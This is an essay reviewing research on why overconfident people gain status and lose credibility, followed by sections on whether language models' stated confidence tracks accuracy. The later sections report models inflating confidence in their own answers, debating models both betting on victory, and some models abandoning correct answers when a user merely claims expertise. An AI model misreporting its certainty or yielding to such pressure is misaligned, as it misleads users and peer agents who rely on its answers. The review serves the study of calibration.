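Dominance may also bring influence without making the dominant person look competent. Cheng and colleagues (2013) distinguish dominance, getting one's way through intimidation, from prestige, which people earn through skill and expertise. They found that both lead to influence. On this view, group members might give way to a forceful colleague because arguing is unpleasant.

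Dominance also seems to raise status for less time than prestige does. Darwinian Business' *The rise and fall of the dominant leader* (2019) describes a study of student groups in which dominance raised status at first but lost its effect within weeks, while prestige raised it strongly over the semester. The researchers tested whether dominant students had gained status by appearing skilled and concluded that they had not. That contradicts Anderson and Kilduff's explanation, although the two teams define dominance somewhat differently. People may see an assertive person who offers many answers as skilled without thinking the same of someone who threatens them.

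In *Overconfidence and the Pursuit of High-Status Positions* (2024), Mayoral, Ronay and Oostrom argue that perceived competence can't fully explain why overconfident people gain status. They propose that overconfident people also want status more and pursue it in dominant ways, and their first two studies supported this. If they are right, some of the status that Anderson and colleagues attributed to seeming competent may have come from trying harder to get ahead.

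### Whether overconfidence causes the gain in status

All the results so far are correlations, and a third trait could explain them. Outgoing people, for example, might think well of themselves and also be more popular, with neither causing the other. Anderson and colleagues addressed this objection most directly in their third study, where they chose at random which students to make overconfident. They gave 40 of 80 students inflated feedback about their performance and told the rest how they had really done. The students given inflated feedback had an average status rating of 4.74, compared with 4.10 for the others.

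Random assignment rules out personality and real skill as explanations, apart from chance differences between the groups. But most of the students had overrated themselves from the start. The flattering feedback let the first group go on doing so, without making them more overconfident. The experiment therefore compared them with students whose overconfidence accurate feedback had just corrected.

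It therefore leaves open whether overconfidence raised one group's status or disappointment lowered the other's. Students who have just learned that they did worse than they thought may be quiet and distracted for a while, whatever their usual confidence, unlike people who have always had a modest and accurate view of their ability. To separate the two explanations, an experiment would need a third group of people who were well calibrated to begin with, or feedback that raised people's confidence above its starting point.

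The sample was also small. With 40 people in each group, an experiment has an 80% chance of detecting a true difference only if it is at least about 0.63 standard deviations. An effect of 0.18 standard deviations, like that of the reviewer's certainty in Løhre and colleagues' experiment, would reach statistical significance only about one time in eight with a sample this small. Confidence may well affect status in a face-to-face group more than a written reviewer's certainty affects attitudes. Still, significant results from small experiments tend to exaggerate the effect, so the true advantage is probably smaller than the gap between 4.74 and 4.10.

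### Whether the desire for status breeds overconfidence

Overconfidence may bring status, but this would explain why it is common only if the prospect of status also encourages people to be overconfident. Anderson and colleagues' fifth study found that people with a stronger desire for status were more overconfident about how their performance compared with others'. In the sixth, the researchers experimentally raised people's desire for status, and this also increased their overconfidence.

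The link between desire for status and overconfidence is the only part of the account for which FORRT's *A status-enhancement account of overconfidence*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists a replication. Mayiwar and colleagues (2026), in *Desire for Status Is Positively Associated with Overconfidence*, repeated the fifth study as a registered report, which means the journal accepted their plan before the results were known. They confirmed the association, but a person one standard deviation higher in desire for status was only 0.19 standard deviations more overconfident (95% interval 0.09 to 0.28), less than half the original figure of 0.42. With a different measure of desire for status, the figure was 0.31 (0.22 to 0.39).

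Mayiwar and colleagues then tested whether the desire for status causes overconfidence. They put some people in a competitive group setting and others in a cooperative one, expecting competition to make people want status more and therefore overrate themselves. Competition increased the desire for status by 0.34 standard deviations (0.18 to 0.51), and people who wanted status more were also more overconfident, with a coefficient of 0.38 (0.31 to 0.46). But the competitive setting had no detectable direct effect on overconfidence.

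The two findings are compatible, because multiplying the coefficients gives an expected effect of only 0.13, which a study could easily miss. But they don't establish that the desire for status causes overconfidence. The researchers randomly assigned people to compete or cooperate, but they didn't randomly assign the desire for status. Some other trait, such as narcissism, might make people both want status and overrate themselves. The best evidence for causation is still the original sixth study, and the atlas lists no replication of it.

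The atlas also lists no replication of the first three studies, the ones that tested whether overconfidence raises status. One successful replication is therefore stronger evidence about who becomes overconfident than about what they gain from it.

### Larger and longer studies

Other researchers have tested the gain in status in new settings, without repeating the original procedures. *The Social Advantage of Miscalibrated Individuals* (2019) reports four studies with a total of 152,661 people. The studies found that people from higher social classes tend to be more overconfident, partly because they have a stronger desire for social rank. In the preregistered third study, they were more overconfident even on a task where they performed no better than anyone else.

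Only the fourth study tested whether overconfidence was an advantage. In its mock job interview, held in a laboratory, more overconfident people came across as more competent and seemed more likely to attain rank. This is the same sequence that Anderson and colleagues proposed, in a setting where first impressions have real consequences. However, most people in the large total sample took part only in the research on class, so its size does little to strengthen this finding. Social class may also affect interviews in other ways. For example, applicants from wealthier families might have had more practice, and their polish could impress an interviewer whether or not they overrated themselves.

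A study of 894 Australian schoolboys found more mixed results. Sean Murphy and colleagues measured the boys' athletic and academic ability and asked them how they compared with their peers. They gauged popularity by having each boy name up to ten of his closest friends at the school. In *Can you really fake it until you make it*, an article for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, Murphy explains that boys who overrated their sporting ability tended to become more popular over time. Those who overrated their academic ability did not, and within a single survey they were less popular than boys of similar ability who rated themselves lower.

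Murphy describes the effects on later popularity as "not large" and suggests that sport may have mattered more at an all-boys school. That would fit the status-enhancement account, since a group has no reason to give status for an ability it doesn't value. But this explanation came after the results, and popularity is a loose measure of status, since a boy can have many friends but little influence, or the reverse. The study also cannot rule out that boys rated their sporting ability highly because they knew of some promise that the school's fitness tests missed.

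Together, these studies make it more likely that overconfidence can improve a person's standing, but the advantage seems to be modest and to depend on the group. The schoolboys gained from overconfidence about sport but not about schoolwork, and dominant students gained status only at first. No large experiment has raised the confidence of randomly chosen people and then followed their status over months.

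### Competing to sell advice

The pressure to sound sure is more obvious when people earn money by attracting listeners. Radzevick and Moore (2011), in *Competing to Be Certain (But Wrong)*, studied this by having people sell advice to buyers, who earned money by guessing people's weights from photographs. Before choosing an adviser, buyers could see how confident each one was, but not which weights the adviser had picked (Crossing Wall Street, *Humans prefer cockiness to expertise*). At the start, buyers therefore had mainly confidence to judge advisers by.

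More confident advisers attracted more buyers from the start, and advisers responded by giving increasingly precise answers as the game went on. This escalation disappeared when each buyer dealt with one adviser and only had to decide whether to buy. Advisers were still overconfident in that version, and overconfidence still helped them sell, but competition made the overconfidence worse.

Suppose, for example, that four advisers are each right 60% of the time. If they all say "60%", each can expect a quarter of the customers. An adviser who says "75%" will attract customers from the other three, who must raise their figures to win them back. Once all four say "75%", each has a quarter of the customers again, but all are overconfident by 15 percentage points. No adviser has gained customers, but any who returned to "60%" would lose some.

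Unlike the friends in the restaurant game, an adviser who has already made the sale doesn't lose when the customer guesses wrong. The experiment therefore clearly shows that unjustified confidence can win influence, though customers can buy a stranger's advice without respecting the stranger. Status in a team falls between the two cases, because a team-mate who leads the group to a bad decision shares in the failure but may still keep the influence gained by sounding sure.

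In later rounds, the buyers tended to avoid advisers who had been wrong before, but their preference for confidence outweighed this.

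## The view that listeners judge calibration, and what exposure costs

Radzevick and Moore's customers kept favouring confident advisers despite the advisers' past mistakes. However, Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues (2007) found in *Calibration Trumps Confidence as a Basis for Witness Credibility* that an error damaged a witness's credibility with mock jurors more if the witness had been confident about it. After the error, the less confident witness could even seem more credible than the confident one.

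Their explanation is that listeners assume a speaker is calibrated until the speaker makes a confident error. A hesitant error does not contradict this assumption, because calibrated people expect to be wrong about some of the things they are unsure of.

Suppose a juror thinks that 80% of witnesses are careful and 20% are bold. Careful witnesses are right 95% of the time when they say they are sure, and bold ones 60% of the time. When they say they are unsure, both kinds are right 60% of the time. The juror should therefore expect a new witness's "sure" statements to be right 88% of the time. If the witness is then sure about something and wrong, the probability that she is careful falls to

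$$\frac{0.8 \times 0.05}{0.8 \times 0.05 + 0.2 \times 0.40} = \frac{1}{3}$$

and the juror should expect her next "sure" statement to be right only 72% of the time. If she had been unsure and wrong, the figure would have stayed at 88%, because careful and bold witnesses make that kind of mistake equally often. It is therefore consistent to follow the confidence heuristic with a stranger and abandon it after one confident mistake.

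### Witnesses who make mistakes

*Courtroom Confidence Backfires When a Witness Makes an Error* (Jarrett, 2007) describes the two experiments. In the first, 48 students each read one of four versions of a courtroom transcript about a campus theft. The key witness was either absolutely sure or admitted uncertainty. In half the versions, the witness also mistakenly said the thief left the victim's room an hour and a half earlier than the victim said.

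Students who read a version without the mistake found the confident witness more credible, while those who read about the mistake found the uncertain witness more credible. An uncertain prosecution witness who had made the mistake was as likely to produce a guilty verdict as a confident one who had made none. But with only about 12 students reading each version, the experiment could easily have missed a real difference between those two.

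In the second experiment, 103 people compared two witnesses who gave conflicting accounts of a car accident. They found the confident witness more credible until they learned that both witnesses had been wrong about what they themselves were doing earlier that day. After that, they found the unsure witness more credible. The mistake had nothing to do with the collision, so people must have changed their opinion of the speaker as well as of the mistaken statement. The researchers compared a confident error to a clock's thirteenth stroke, which casts doubt on the previous twelve.

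MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney (2008), in *The Benefits of Knowing What You Know (and What You Don't)*, ran two more experiments with opposing witnesses to a car accident. Whom people believed depended on whether the witnesses "were justified in believing what they believed", not on confidence or accuracy alone. In one experiment, a confident witness who had made a mistake regained credibility when the mistake turned out to be reasonable.

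*Speaker Trustworthiness* (2023) repeats that experiment online with 108 people. The two witnesses disagreed about which car was at fault. Both identified the same man as a passenger, but only one was sure. Participants said which witness they believed, then learned that both had picked the wrong man, and finally learned that the real passenger had an identical twin who was also friends with the driver. In a companion experiment with 109 people, the witnesses had picked the right man, but camera footage showed that they could not have seen his face. The table shows how many people believed the confident witness at each stage.

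| What participants learned | At first | After learning who the passenger was | After learning what the witnesses could see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong man, but the passenger had a twin | 63% | 22% | 63% |
| Right man, but his face was not visible | 65% | 74% | 49% |

The confident witness lost trust by being wrong and regained most of it once people saw that anyone might have made the same mistake. On a scale from 1 to 6, his credibility fell from 4.38 to 2.67, then rose to 4.07. In the 2008 experiment, it had returned to about its original level. In the companion experiment, being right by luck did not protect his credibility.

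These results suggest that listeners object more to unjustified confidence than to error. Judging calibration requires many answers, and a juror hears only a few, so it is sensible for the juror to ask instead whether the witness had good reason to be sure.

The unsure witness's credibility hardly changed in either experiment, even when he turned out to be right. Hedging therefore carried little risk later, but it put him at a disadvantage at the start, when nearly two thirds of participants sided with his confident opponent.

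### Whether exposure costs a group member status

If exposure is this damaging, overconfidence may be a poor way to gain status. The 2012 status studies could not settle this, because their participants were unlikely to discover one another's real ability. In *When Overconfidence Is Revealed to Others*, Kennedy, Anderson and Moore (2013) therefore had group members rate one another's status twice, first after working together and again after learning how well each person had performed.

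The researchers were interested in net status, meaning the status a person gains from overconfidence minus the status she loses when it is exposed. Suppose two members of a group are equally mediocre. Before the results come out, the group gives the overconfident one a status rating of 5.0 and the modest one 4.4. If the overconfident member then falls to 4.6, exposure has lowered her rating by 0.4 points, but it is still 0.2 points higher than if she had been modest. The status-enhancement account would fail only if she fell far enough below 4.4 to cancel the benefit of having ranked higher before she was exposed.

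Kennedy and her colleagues found no such fall in three studies. Some measured overconfidence that arose naturally in groups, and others created it experimentally. *Is Overconfidence a Social Liability?* (Tenney, Meikle and colleagues, 2019) summarises the results. Confident people had higher status at first. After seeing objective results, others gave the overconfident no less status than people who had judged themselves accurately. Those who had acted confident through their posture and tone of voice still had more status and influence.

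Finding no penalty is a weaker result than finding a lasting advantage, since a small study can miss a slight penalty. But the weaker result is enough for the status-enhancement account, because a person who gains status early and later falls back to the level of modest colleagues has still benefited overall.

Participants in the two lines of research also made different judgments. A juror has to decide whether to believe a witness, with little information beyond the testimony. Group members may still respect a colleague who overrated her test score if she was friendly or kept the discussion moving. Someone could therefore lose credibility on questions of fact but keep much of their status.

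### Confidence in words and confidence in manner

The 2019 paper brought together researchers from both sides. Elizabeth Tenney had led the witness experiments, and two of her co-authors, Don Moore and Cameron Anderson, had worked on the status studies. They noticed that speakers in the experiments that found a penalty had put their confidence into words, while people in the group studies had conveyed it mostly through their manner. A study of job applicants by Tenney and Spellman also found a penalty for confidence put into words. People preferred the overconfident applicants until they learned that these applicants had exaggerated a crucial skill, then passed them over for others who were no more skilled.

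To compare the two, Tenney and colleagues asked 444 people online to choose a partner for the task of guessing emotions from photographs of faces. The average of the partners' scores would set the participant's chance of winning $50. Both candidates had already done a practice round.

Some participants read what the candidates had said about their performance on the task. The confident man was sure he had done better than "the vast majority of people who completed the task", and the cautious man thought he had probably scored below average. Other participants watched 30-second videos in which the men talked only about their backgrounds, such as where they came from. The confident man stretched his arms across the neighbouring chairs and spoke in a strong voice, while the cautious man leaned forward, looked down and spoke softly. Participants chose a partner, learned that both men had scored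 below average, and chose again.

The researchers repeated the experiment with a harder task, guessing people's ages, and then with two women. In a laboratory version, participants met the candidates in person instead of watching videos and learned that both had average scores. The table shows how many people chose the confident candidate before and after hearing the scores.

| Experiment | Participants | Confidence in words | Confidence in manner |
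|---|---|---|---|
| Two men, guessing emotions | 444 | 68%, then 40% | 69%, then 67% |
| Two men, guessing ages | 201 | 59%, then 36% | 69%, then 66% |
| Two women, guessing emotions | 311 | 69%, then 38% | 71%, then 66% |
| Two men, in the laboratory | 256 | 60%, then 37% | 66%, then 65% |

A confident manner did not protect people from the effect of a bad score. In the first experiment, participants rated how much they wanted each man as a partner on a six-point scale. The rating of the man with the confident manner fell from 4.12 to 2.82. The rating of the man who had boasted fell slightly further, from 4.39 to 2.80.

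The cautious candidates differed more. One had said, correctly, that he probably scored below average, and his rating stayed at 3.19. The other had only looked timid, and his rating dropped from 3.07 to 2.45. This contrast accounted for about two thirds of the difference between words and manner in that experiment. A verbal boast hurt a candidate mainly because the other candidate had also made a statement about his own score, and that statement was accurate. In the laboratory version, boasting also lowered the speaker's own rating more, by 0.89 points compared with 0.41 for the man with a confident manner.

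The ratings measure how much participants wanted to work with a candidate, which is not the same as the candidate's status. But in the two experiments that also measured willingness to follow the candidate's lead, the two ratings correlated at about 0.7 or higher. The findings therefore probably apply to influence as well.

### Plausible deniability

Tenney and colleagues think a confident manner escapes punishment because it leaves room for denial. A score can disprove someone's claim to have beaten most people, but a loud voice doesn't correspond to being 60% or 95% sure, and it may reflect the speaker's general temperament rather than any view of the task. If the speaker does badly, observers can say she never claimed she would do well.

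In their next experiment, with 462 people, both candidates responded to their poor scores by saying they had expected them and had never been confident in their ability. Participants found the man who had shown confidence only in his manner more believable (3.63 out of 6) than the man who had stated his confidence (2.33).

Another possibility was that people like a confident manner so much that they forgive the errors that come with it. To test this, the researchers showed 536 people the same short videos of two men answering questions on an iPad. One man nodded and tapped the screen fluidly, while the other hesitated and moved his head from side to side. Half the participants believed the men were doing the emotion task, and half believed they were rating products online. Both men then turned out to have scored below average on the emotion task.

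The share of participants who chose the confident man fell from 83% to 47% when they thought they had watched the men doing that task, but only from 77% to 63% when they thought they had watched them rating products. The behaviour was the same in both conditions, so its appeal cannot explain the difference; the man's confidence counted against him once observers could connect it to a particular result.

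The last experiment tested advisers instead of partners. In it, 302 students watched five-second clips of two employees recommending business decisions, and later learned that each had been right once and wrong once. One group heard the recommendations, so they could tell which decisions the advisers were confident about. A second group also read a statement of how confident each adviser was, and a third watched without sound.

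| What participants received | Thought the confident adviser was better, before the outcomes | After the outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Video with sound and a written statement | 71% | 42% |
| Video with sound | 83% | 45% |
| Video without sound | 73% | 56% |

Adding an explicit statement made little difference once people could hear what the confidence was about. Even without sound, the confident adviser lost most of his advantage, and participants rated the two men almost equally competent (3.50 and 3.53 out of 6). They still took his manner as a sign that he was more confident about his decisions, so they had not simply overlooked his overconfidence.

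The contrast between words and manner is therefore partly a contrast between confidence about the task and confidence in general. In the earlier experiments, the written statements were about the practice round, while the men on video talked about where they came from. None of the experiments tested a general boast such as "I'm good at most things". If the explanation is right, a bad score should do little to discredit such a boast.

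People can also make verbal claims hard to disprove. Nathan Meikle, another of the researchers, told Roddel (2018), in *Sidestepping the Pitfalls of Overconfidence with Plausible Deniability*, that bold claims about the future are somewhat protected because nobody can prove them wrong at the time. A coach who promises an undefeated season is much less protected, since one loss will prove the coach wrong.

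This account explains much of the disagreement over exposure. The overconfident people in the 2012 study talked more and seemed more relaxed, but they rarely said how sure they were, so others who later learned their scores had no particular claim to hold against them. The experiments involved strangers, however, and the researchers suggest that friends and colleagues may be better at recognising an overconfident manner. Such a manner may therefore protect people less in a team that has worked together for years.

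### What keeps confidence honest

Exposure corrects a listener's opinion of one speaker, and the prospect of it can also make other speakers more careful. Vullioud, Clément and colleagues (2017), in *Confidence as an Expression of Commitment*, propose that a person who speaks confidently makes a commitment and accepts a penalty if the message proves unreliable. Listeners then have a reason to believe confident statements, because a speaker who expected to be wrong would avoid that risk.

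*Speaker Trustworthiness* reports results that supported this idea. Confident speakers were more likely to be believed, and they suffered greater losses when they were wrong. Mistaken speakers suffered smaller losses if people had trusted them for some other reason, such as a good record. Listeners seem to have objected specifically to the broken commitment, because the reason for their trust should not have mattered if they were only punishing speakers for misleading them.

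A simple calculation shows how large the cost must be. Let $g$ be what a speaker gains by sounding sure, $c$ the loss of reputation when listeners hold a confident error against the speaker, $s$ the share of such errors that they hold against the speaker, and $p$ the probability that the speaker is right. Sounding sure pays on average when $g$ is greater than $(1-p)sc$, or

$$p > 1 - \frac{g}{sc}$$

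Suppose a caught error harms a speaker four times as much as sounding sure helps. If listeners catch every error, the speaker benefits from sounding sure only when they are more than 75% likely to be right, and a listener who knows this can learn something from the speaker's confidence. If listeners catch only half the errors, the threshold drops to 50%. If they catch fewer than a quarter, the speaker benefits from sounding sure about everything, and listeners can no longer learn anything from the speaker's confidence. Expressing confidence in a way the speaker can later deny also lowers the threshold, because listeners excuse some of the errors they notice.

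Listeners can catch errors only if they get feedback. In *Cheap Talk and Credibility*, Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013) found that people gave low credibility ratings to confident advisers who had been wrong, provided they could see the advisers' accuracy. When accuracy was hidden or costly to check, confident advisers swayed people whether or not they were accurate. People were also less interested in paying to see an adviser's record when the adviser was more confident. This is a serious weakness in the calibration view as a description of everyday life, because confidence can discourage the checking that would expose an adviser's errors.

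Feedback also does little to help listeners who forget how confident each speaker was. *You Seem Certain but You Were Wrong Before* describes a study of children and adults, *Accuracy, Confidence, and Calibration*, that tested this with two witnesses to an accident. Each witness was right once and wrong once. One was confident both times, while the other was confident only when she was right. Both then made further statements confidently, and participants said whom they believed.

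Each witness had made one error, so participants could not choose between them by counting errors. They had to remember how confident each witness had been about each statement and whether it had proved correct. Adults who could give the task their full attention believed the calibrated witness. Five- and six-year-olds, and adults who had to do another mental task at the same time, believed the witness who was always confident. *Accuracy, Confidence, and Calibration* found that the children used confidence and accuracy separately to judge whom to believe, but did not combine them into a judgment of calibration. Busy adults in a meeting may also believe the most confident speaker, even when every mistake eventually comes to light.

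## Whether an agent's stated certainty tracks its accuracy

Following the most confident speaker works for people to the extent that those who know more also sound more certain. A language-model agent that follows its most confident peer relies on the same link between knowledge and confidence, and in language models that link can fail in two ways.

An agent with poor discrimination sounds equally sure of its right and wrong answers, so its stated confidence doesn't help its peers choose between them. Poor calibration can be less serious. Suppose each copy of a model says "95%" when it is right 70% of the time and "85%" when it is right 40% of the time. Following the surer copy still works better than picking at random, because all the copies exaggerate in the same way. Poor calibration does harm when some agents exaggerate more than others, or when someone uses a single stated confidence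 to decide whether an answer needs checking.

### Numbers near the top of the scale

*Correction or Manipulation?* (Basta, Haghighi and colleagues, 2026) studied how seven models respond when a user disputes their answers to questions on subjects such as law, health and mathematics. The models were GPT-6 Luna, GPT-6 Luna Pro, DeepSeek-V3.2, Llama 3.3 70B and three sizes of Ministral 3. Their stated confidence was mostly between 83 and 99, even on wrong answers, so the researchers could not use it to sort the questions. The paper does not give the range for each model, so the two GPT-6 models, which are much newer than those in most research on stated confidence, may have done better than the rest.

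The models differed far more in accuracy than in stated confidence. On 360 multiple-choice questions, GPT-6 Luna Pro answered 82% correctly and the smallest Ministral model answered 40% correctly. If both usually stated about 90% confidence, the first would be overconfident by 8 points and the second by 50. A listener then couldn't tell from their stated confidence that one was right about twice as often as the other.

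A narrow range of stated confidence leaves little room for differences between answers, though a model could still discriminate well by saying 98 when it is right and 88 when it is wrong. Zhang and colleagues compared stated confidence with token-probability confidence in 30 Llama, Mistral and Qwen models. Across individual answers, the average correlation was only 0.135. At that size, one measure accounts for about 2% of the variation in the other. The correlation rose to 0.48 when they first averaged over the answers for each combination of model, task and prompt. The lower figure matters more to a listener, who has to judge individual answers.

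Even a strong correlation between the two measures would not have shown that either was accurate. On a task about humorous alterations of names, they agreed fairly well although the models often chose the wrong answer.

Zhang and colleagues also compared stated confidence with accuracy. Base models, which have only learned to predict text, had an average expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.19, compared with 0.29 for instruction-tuned models, which have had further training to follow requests. The tuned models' stated confidence followed token probabilities slightly more closely (0.17 against 0.12), though the difference could be chance. The extra training seems to have widened the gap between stated confidence and accuracy without weakening the link between stated confidence and token probabilities.

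Models also stated higher confidence when the researchers added criticism, approval or irrelevant text before a question, and that confidence followed token probabilities less closely. Asking the models to report their internal probabilities did not significantly help. When all the example scores in a prompt were the same, the models' own scores tended to bunch together. An agent in a debate reads its peers' praise, objections and sometimes scores before it states its own confidence, so any of these could change that confidence without giving the agent a better reason to be sure.

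### Confidence in one's own answers

Debating agents also rate answers that the conversation presents as their own. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) tested whether this affects a model's confidence. They took exam questions with four options and placed each option in the conversation, one at a time, either as the model's own earlier reply or as part of a user's message. They then measured the model's confidence that the option was right.

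The researchers tested two sizes each of Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3, and later GPT-5.2. They measured confidence in three ways. The table shows how many percentage points higher confidence was when the answer appeared as the model's own.

| How the researchers measured confidence | Average of the six open models | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the word "true" when asked if the answer is correct | 15.8 | 7.6 |
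| A stated percentage | 18.1 | 11.2 |
| A phrase from "very low" to "very high" | 26.8 | 22.2 |

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues call this ownership bias. Flattery would have had the opposite effect, raising the models' confidence in the users' answers. The models would never have chosen many of the answers in this test, so the figures isolate the effect of ownership and do not show how overconfident the models are in normal use. But the same bias appeared on maths problems and open-ended questions, though it was mostly weaker.

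A model's confidence can also be checked without an answer key. Exactly one of the four options is right, so the model's confidence in them should add up to 100%. The average total was between 135% and 243%, depending on the measure, when the answers were presented as the user's, and between 198% and 315% when they were presented as the model's own.

These totals show poor calibration. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also found poor discrimination, with no clear separation between the models' confidence in right answers and in wrong ones. The problem seems to have been worse when answers appeared as the models' own. The models gave one cluster of wrong answers up to 60% confidence in that case, but almost none when the same answers came from a user.

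The size of the bias also varied between models. When stating percentages, Llama 3.1 70B was only 1.5 points more confident in its own answers, while Qwen3 30B was 35 points more confident. Copies of one model would exaggerate by similar amounts, so comparing their stated confidence might still be useful. But suppose Llama and Qwen would both give an answer 50% if it came from a user. If the answer were their own, Llama might give it 52% and Qwen 85%. A third agent that chose the answer with the higher percentage would usually choose Qwen's.

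### Internal confidence and behaviour

The case for models' confidence is stronger when researchers study models' behavior. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek 671B and Qwen 80B 1,000 factual questions with four options each. They used token probabilities to calculate the models' confidence in each answer, then asked the same questions again with a fifth option to abstain.

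GPT-4o abstained on 57% of the questions, and more often when its confidence had been low. A 10-percentage-point rise in confidence lowered its chance of abstaining by about 12 points. Confidence predicted abstention far better than question difficulty did. The other three models showed a similar pattern.

To test whether confidence caused the abstentions, the researchers altered Gemma's activations, the numbers the network computes as it processes text. They averaged the activations over 25 questions where Gemma strongly preferred an answer to abstaining and over 25 where it only slightly preferred one, then used the difference between the averages as a "high-confidence" direction. On new questions, pushing the activations one way along this direction cut abstentions to 7%, and pushing them the other way raised abstentions to 66.5%.

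This is good evidence that an internal signal controls abstention. However, the signal may represent a preference for the fifth option as well as confidence, because the researchers chose the questions partly by how much Gemma favoured abstaining.

Token probabilities also distinguished right answers from wrong ones fairly well. AUROC was 0.90 for GPT-4o, 0.89 for Qwen and 0.83 for DeepSeek, though for Gemma the paper reports both 0.81 and 0.62. DeepSeek discriminated well but was badly calibrated. Its raw probabilities were so overconfident that the researchers had to divide the underlying scores by 29, which brought its ECE below 0.01. They found the divisor using 1,000 other questions with known answers.

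Instruction tuning may be one source of this overconfidence. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that it raised the expected calibration error (ECE) of token-probability confidence in all six of the open models they tested while improving accuracy. In Gemma 3 4B, tuning and the chat format together raised accuracy from 49% to 58% and ECE from 0.06 to 0.42.

GPT-4o made only limited use of its own signal. Its accuracy rose from 63.7% when it had to answer everything to 69.1% when it could abstain. If it had answered the same number of questions but chosen those with the highest token-probability confidence, an AUROC of 0.90 implies that it would have been right more than 90% of the time. (This rough calculation assumes that confidence follows a bell curve for both right and wrong answers.)

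Kumaran and colleagues also asked the models to rate their confidence in their finished answers, from "No chance" to "Almost certain". These ratings distinguished right answers from wrong ones less well than token probabilities did, but they helped predict when a model would abstain even after the researchers controlled for token probabilities. Stated confidence therefore reflects something that also affects behaviour, though not necessarily knowledge. Gemma's activations just before it answered predicted its later rating moderately well, but its accuracy only slightly better than chance (AUROC 0.59).

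In newer models, behaviour can also reveal more about accuracy than stated confidence does. In Basta and colleagues' study, a user sometimes claimed expertise and told the model to change its answer, without giving an argument. GPT-6 Luna changed 7% of its correct answers and 61% of its wrong ones, while DeepSeek-V3.2 changed 82% and 92%. The study used only questions on which a model had given the same answer four times, so GPT-6 Luna's wrong answers were not just one-off errors.

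But GPT-6 Luna may not have been uncertain about those wrong answers beforehand. The user who disputed a wrong answer also supplied the right one, which the model may have recognised only when it saw it. When the user asked it to double-check without suggesting an answer, it changed only 3% of its wrong answers. A model can therefore be good at judging an alternative while giving other agents little indication that its first answer is wrong.

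### Two sides that both expect to win

Measuring calibration normally requires known correct answers, which policy debates lack. Prasad and Nguyen (2025), in *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, avoided this problem by having models bet on a debate that only one of them could win. Two models argued opposite sides of a motion over three rounds. After writing each speech, each model privately stated its chance of winning, from 0 to 100.

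Exactly one side wins each debate, so the two sides' true chances of winning must add up to 100%, an average of 50%. If both sides bet 80% on themselves, their average bet is 30 points too high, whoever wins. Over many debates, the average bet minus 50 therefore gives the average overconfidence, without anyone having to judge the debates.

The researchers ran 60 debates between different models and three more sets of 60 between copies of the same model. The ten models were Claude 3.5 Haiku, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4o mini, o3-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Gemma 3 27B, two from DeepSeek and two from Qwen. All are now well behind the best models.

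| Opponents | Average opening bet | Average closing bet | Debates where both sides ended above 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different models | 72.9% | 83.3% | 61.7% |
| Copies of one model | 64.1% | 75.2% | 35.0% |
| Copies that saw each other's bets | 63.5% | 74.2% | 33.3% |
| Copies told that their chance was exactly 50% | 50.0% | 57.1% | 0% |

Prasad and Nguyen call it logically impossible for both debaters to bet above 75%, which is slightly too strong. Each model bet before reading its opponent's latest speech, so two well-calibrated debaters with different information might occasionally both have good reason to bet that high. But well-calibrated debaters could do this in at most 20 of the 60 debates, and the models did it in 37. If both sides bet high in 20 debates, 20 of those 40 bets lose. For three quarters of all high bets to win, as calibration requires, each of the other 40 debates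 must have exactly one high bet, and that bet must always win.

The rise in confidence is also a mistake, because a well-calibrated debater should not expect its estimate to go up during a debate. If it did, it should already have bet more. An argument that helps one side should also lower the other side's estimate. But both sides' bets rose on average, even when each could see that its opponent was also betting on a win. Telling the models that they had an even chance corrected their opening bets, but the bets still rose afterwards.

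Overestimating one's chance of beating an opponent is a form of overplacement, the error that the human status experiments measure, so this result is closer to those experiments than most tests of models are. In a study that Prasad and Nguyen cite, college debaters also overestimated their chances, putting them at 65% on average, though their estimates varied far more than the models' did.

These figures measure only calibration. The side with the higher bet may still have won more often, in which case the bets would have been useful to a listener. The models were also instructed to argue for one side, which might have made them more confident than they would have been if they were searching together for the right answer.

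### Growing surer while wrong

Agents also became more confident when they worked together. In *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026) ran groups of three, five or seven agents on tasks that included medical questions, financial calculations, ethical judgments and programming. The agents used Llama, Mistral, Qwen, Gemma and GPT-OSS models with between 3 and 120 billion parameters. In most tasks, the agents followed the usual debate procedure for up to five rounds, and they also stated their confidence and saw their peers' confidence scores.

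Confidence rose by 5.54 points in discussions that ended with the right answer and by 10.49 points in those that ended with a wrong one. The table also includes the starting levels implied by these figures, assuming the averages cover the same discussions.

| | Ended right | Ended wrong | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-round confidence (calculated) | 87.6 | 78.9 | 8.7 |
| Final confidence | 93.1 | 89.3 | 3.8 |

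Average confidence was around 90%, roughly 40 points too high, since about half of all tasks ended in a wrong answer.

The shrinking difference in confidence matters more to a listener. Before discussion, groups that would end up wrong were noticeably less sure than groups that would end up right, but more than half of that difference had disappeared by the end. If individual confidence scores had a standard deviation of 10 points throughout, AUROC would have fallen from about 0.73 to 0.60. The paper does not report the spread, and AUROC could have held steady if the scores also became much less varied. But a listener would then have had to notice very small differences between scores close to 90.

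Confidence rose more in discussions that ended with a wrong answer, but it also started lower in them and had more room to rise, so the larger rise does not show that being wrong made agents more confident. Confidence covered about half of the remaining distance to 100 when the group ended up wrong and 45% of it when the group ended up right. Discussion seems to have pushed confidence towards the top of the scale largely regardless of whether the answer was correct.

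After an agent changed its answer, its confidence rose by 10.56 points in discussions that ended with the right answer and by 7.42 points in those that ended with a wrong one. Some of the added confidence may therefore have come from real corrections, but in both cases the agent's peers saw only the higher number.

Pitre and colleagues recommend that designers not use stated confidence alone to decide which agent to trust or when to stop a debate. Their results support this advice especially for final scores, because first-round scores were more closely related to how the discussion ended.

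### Comparing agents on the same question

Even the first-round scores may be less useful to an agent than they look. The averages compare different discussions, many about different questions. If every agent is more confident on easy questions, confidence will predict accuracy across a whole test, even if it doesn't show which of three agents is right about a particular question. The AUROC figures for GPT-4o and the other models have the same limitation. To help an agent choose between peers, the scores would have to measure whether the more confident of two agents is more often right when they disagree about the same question.

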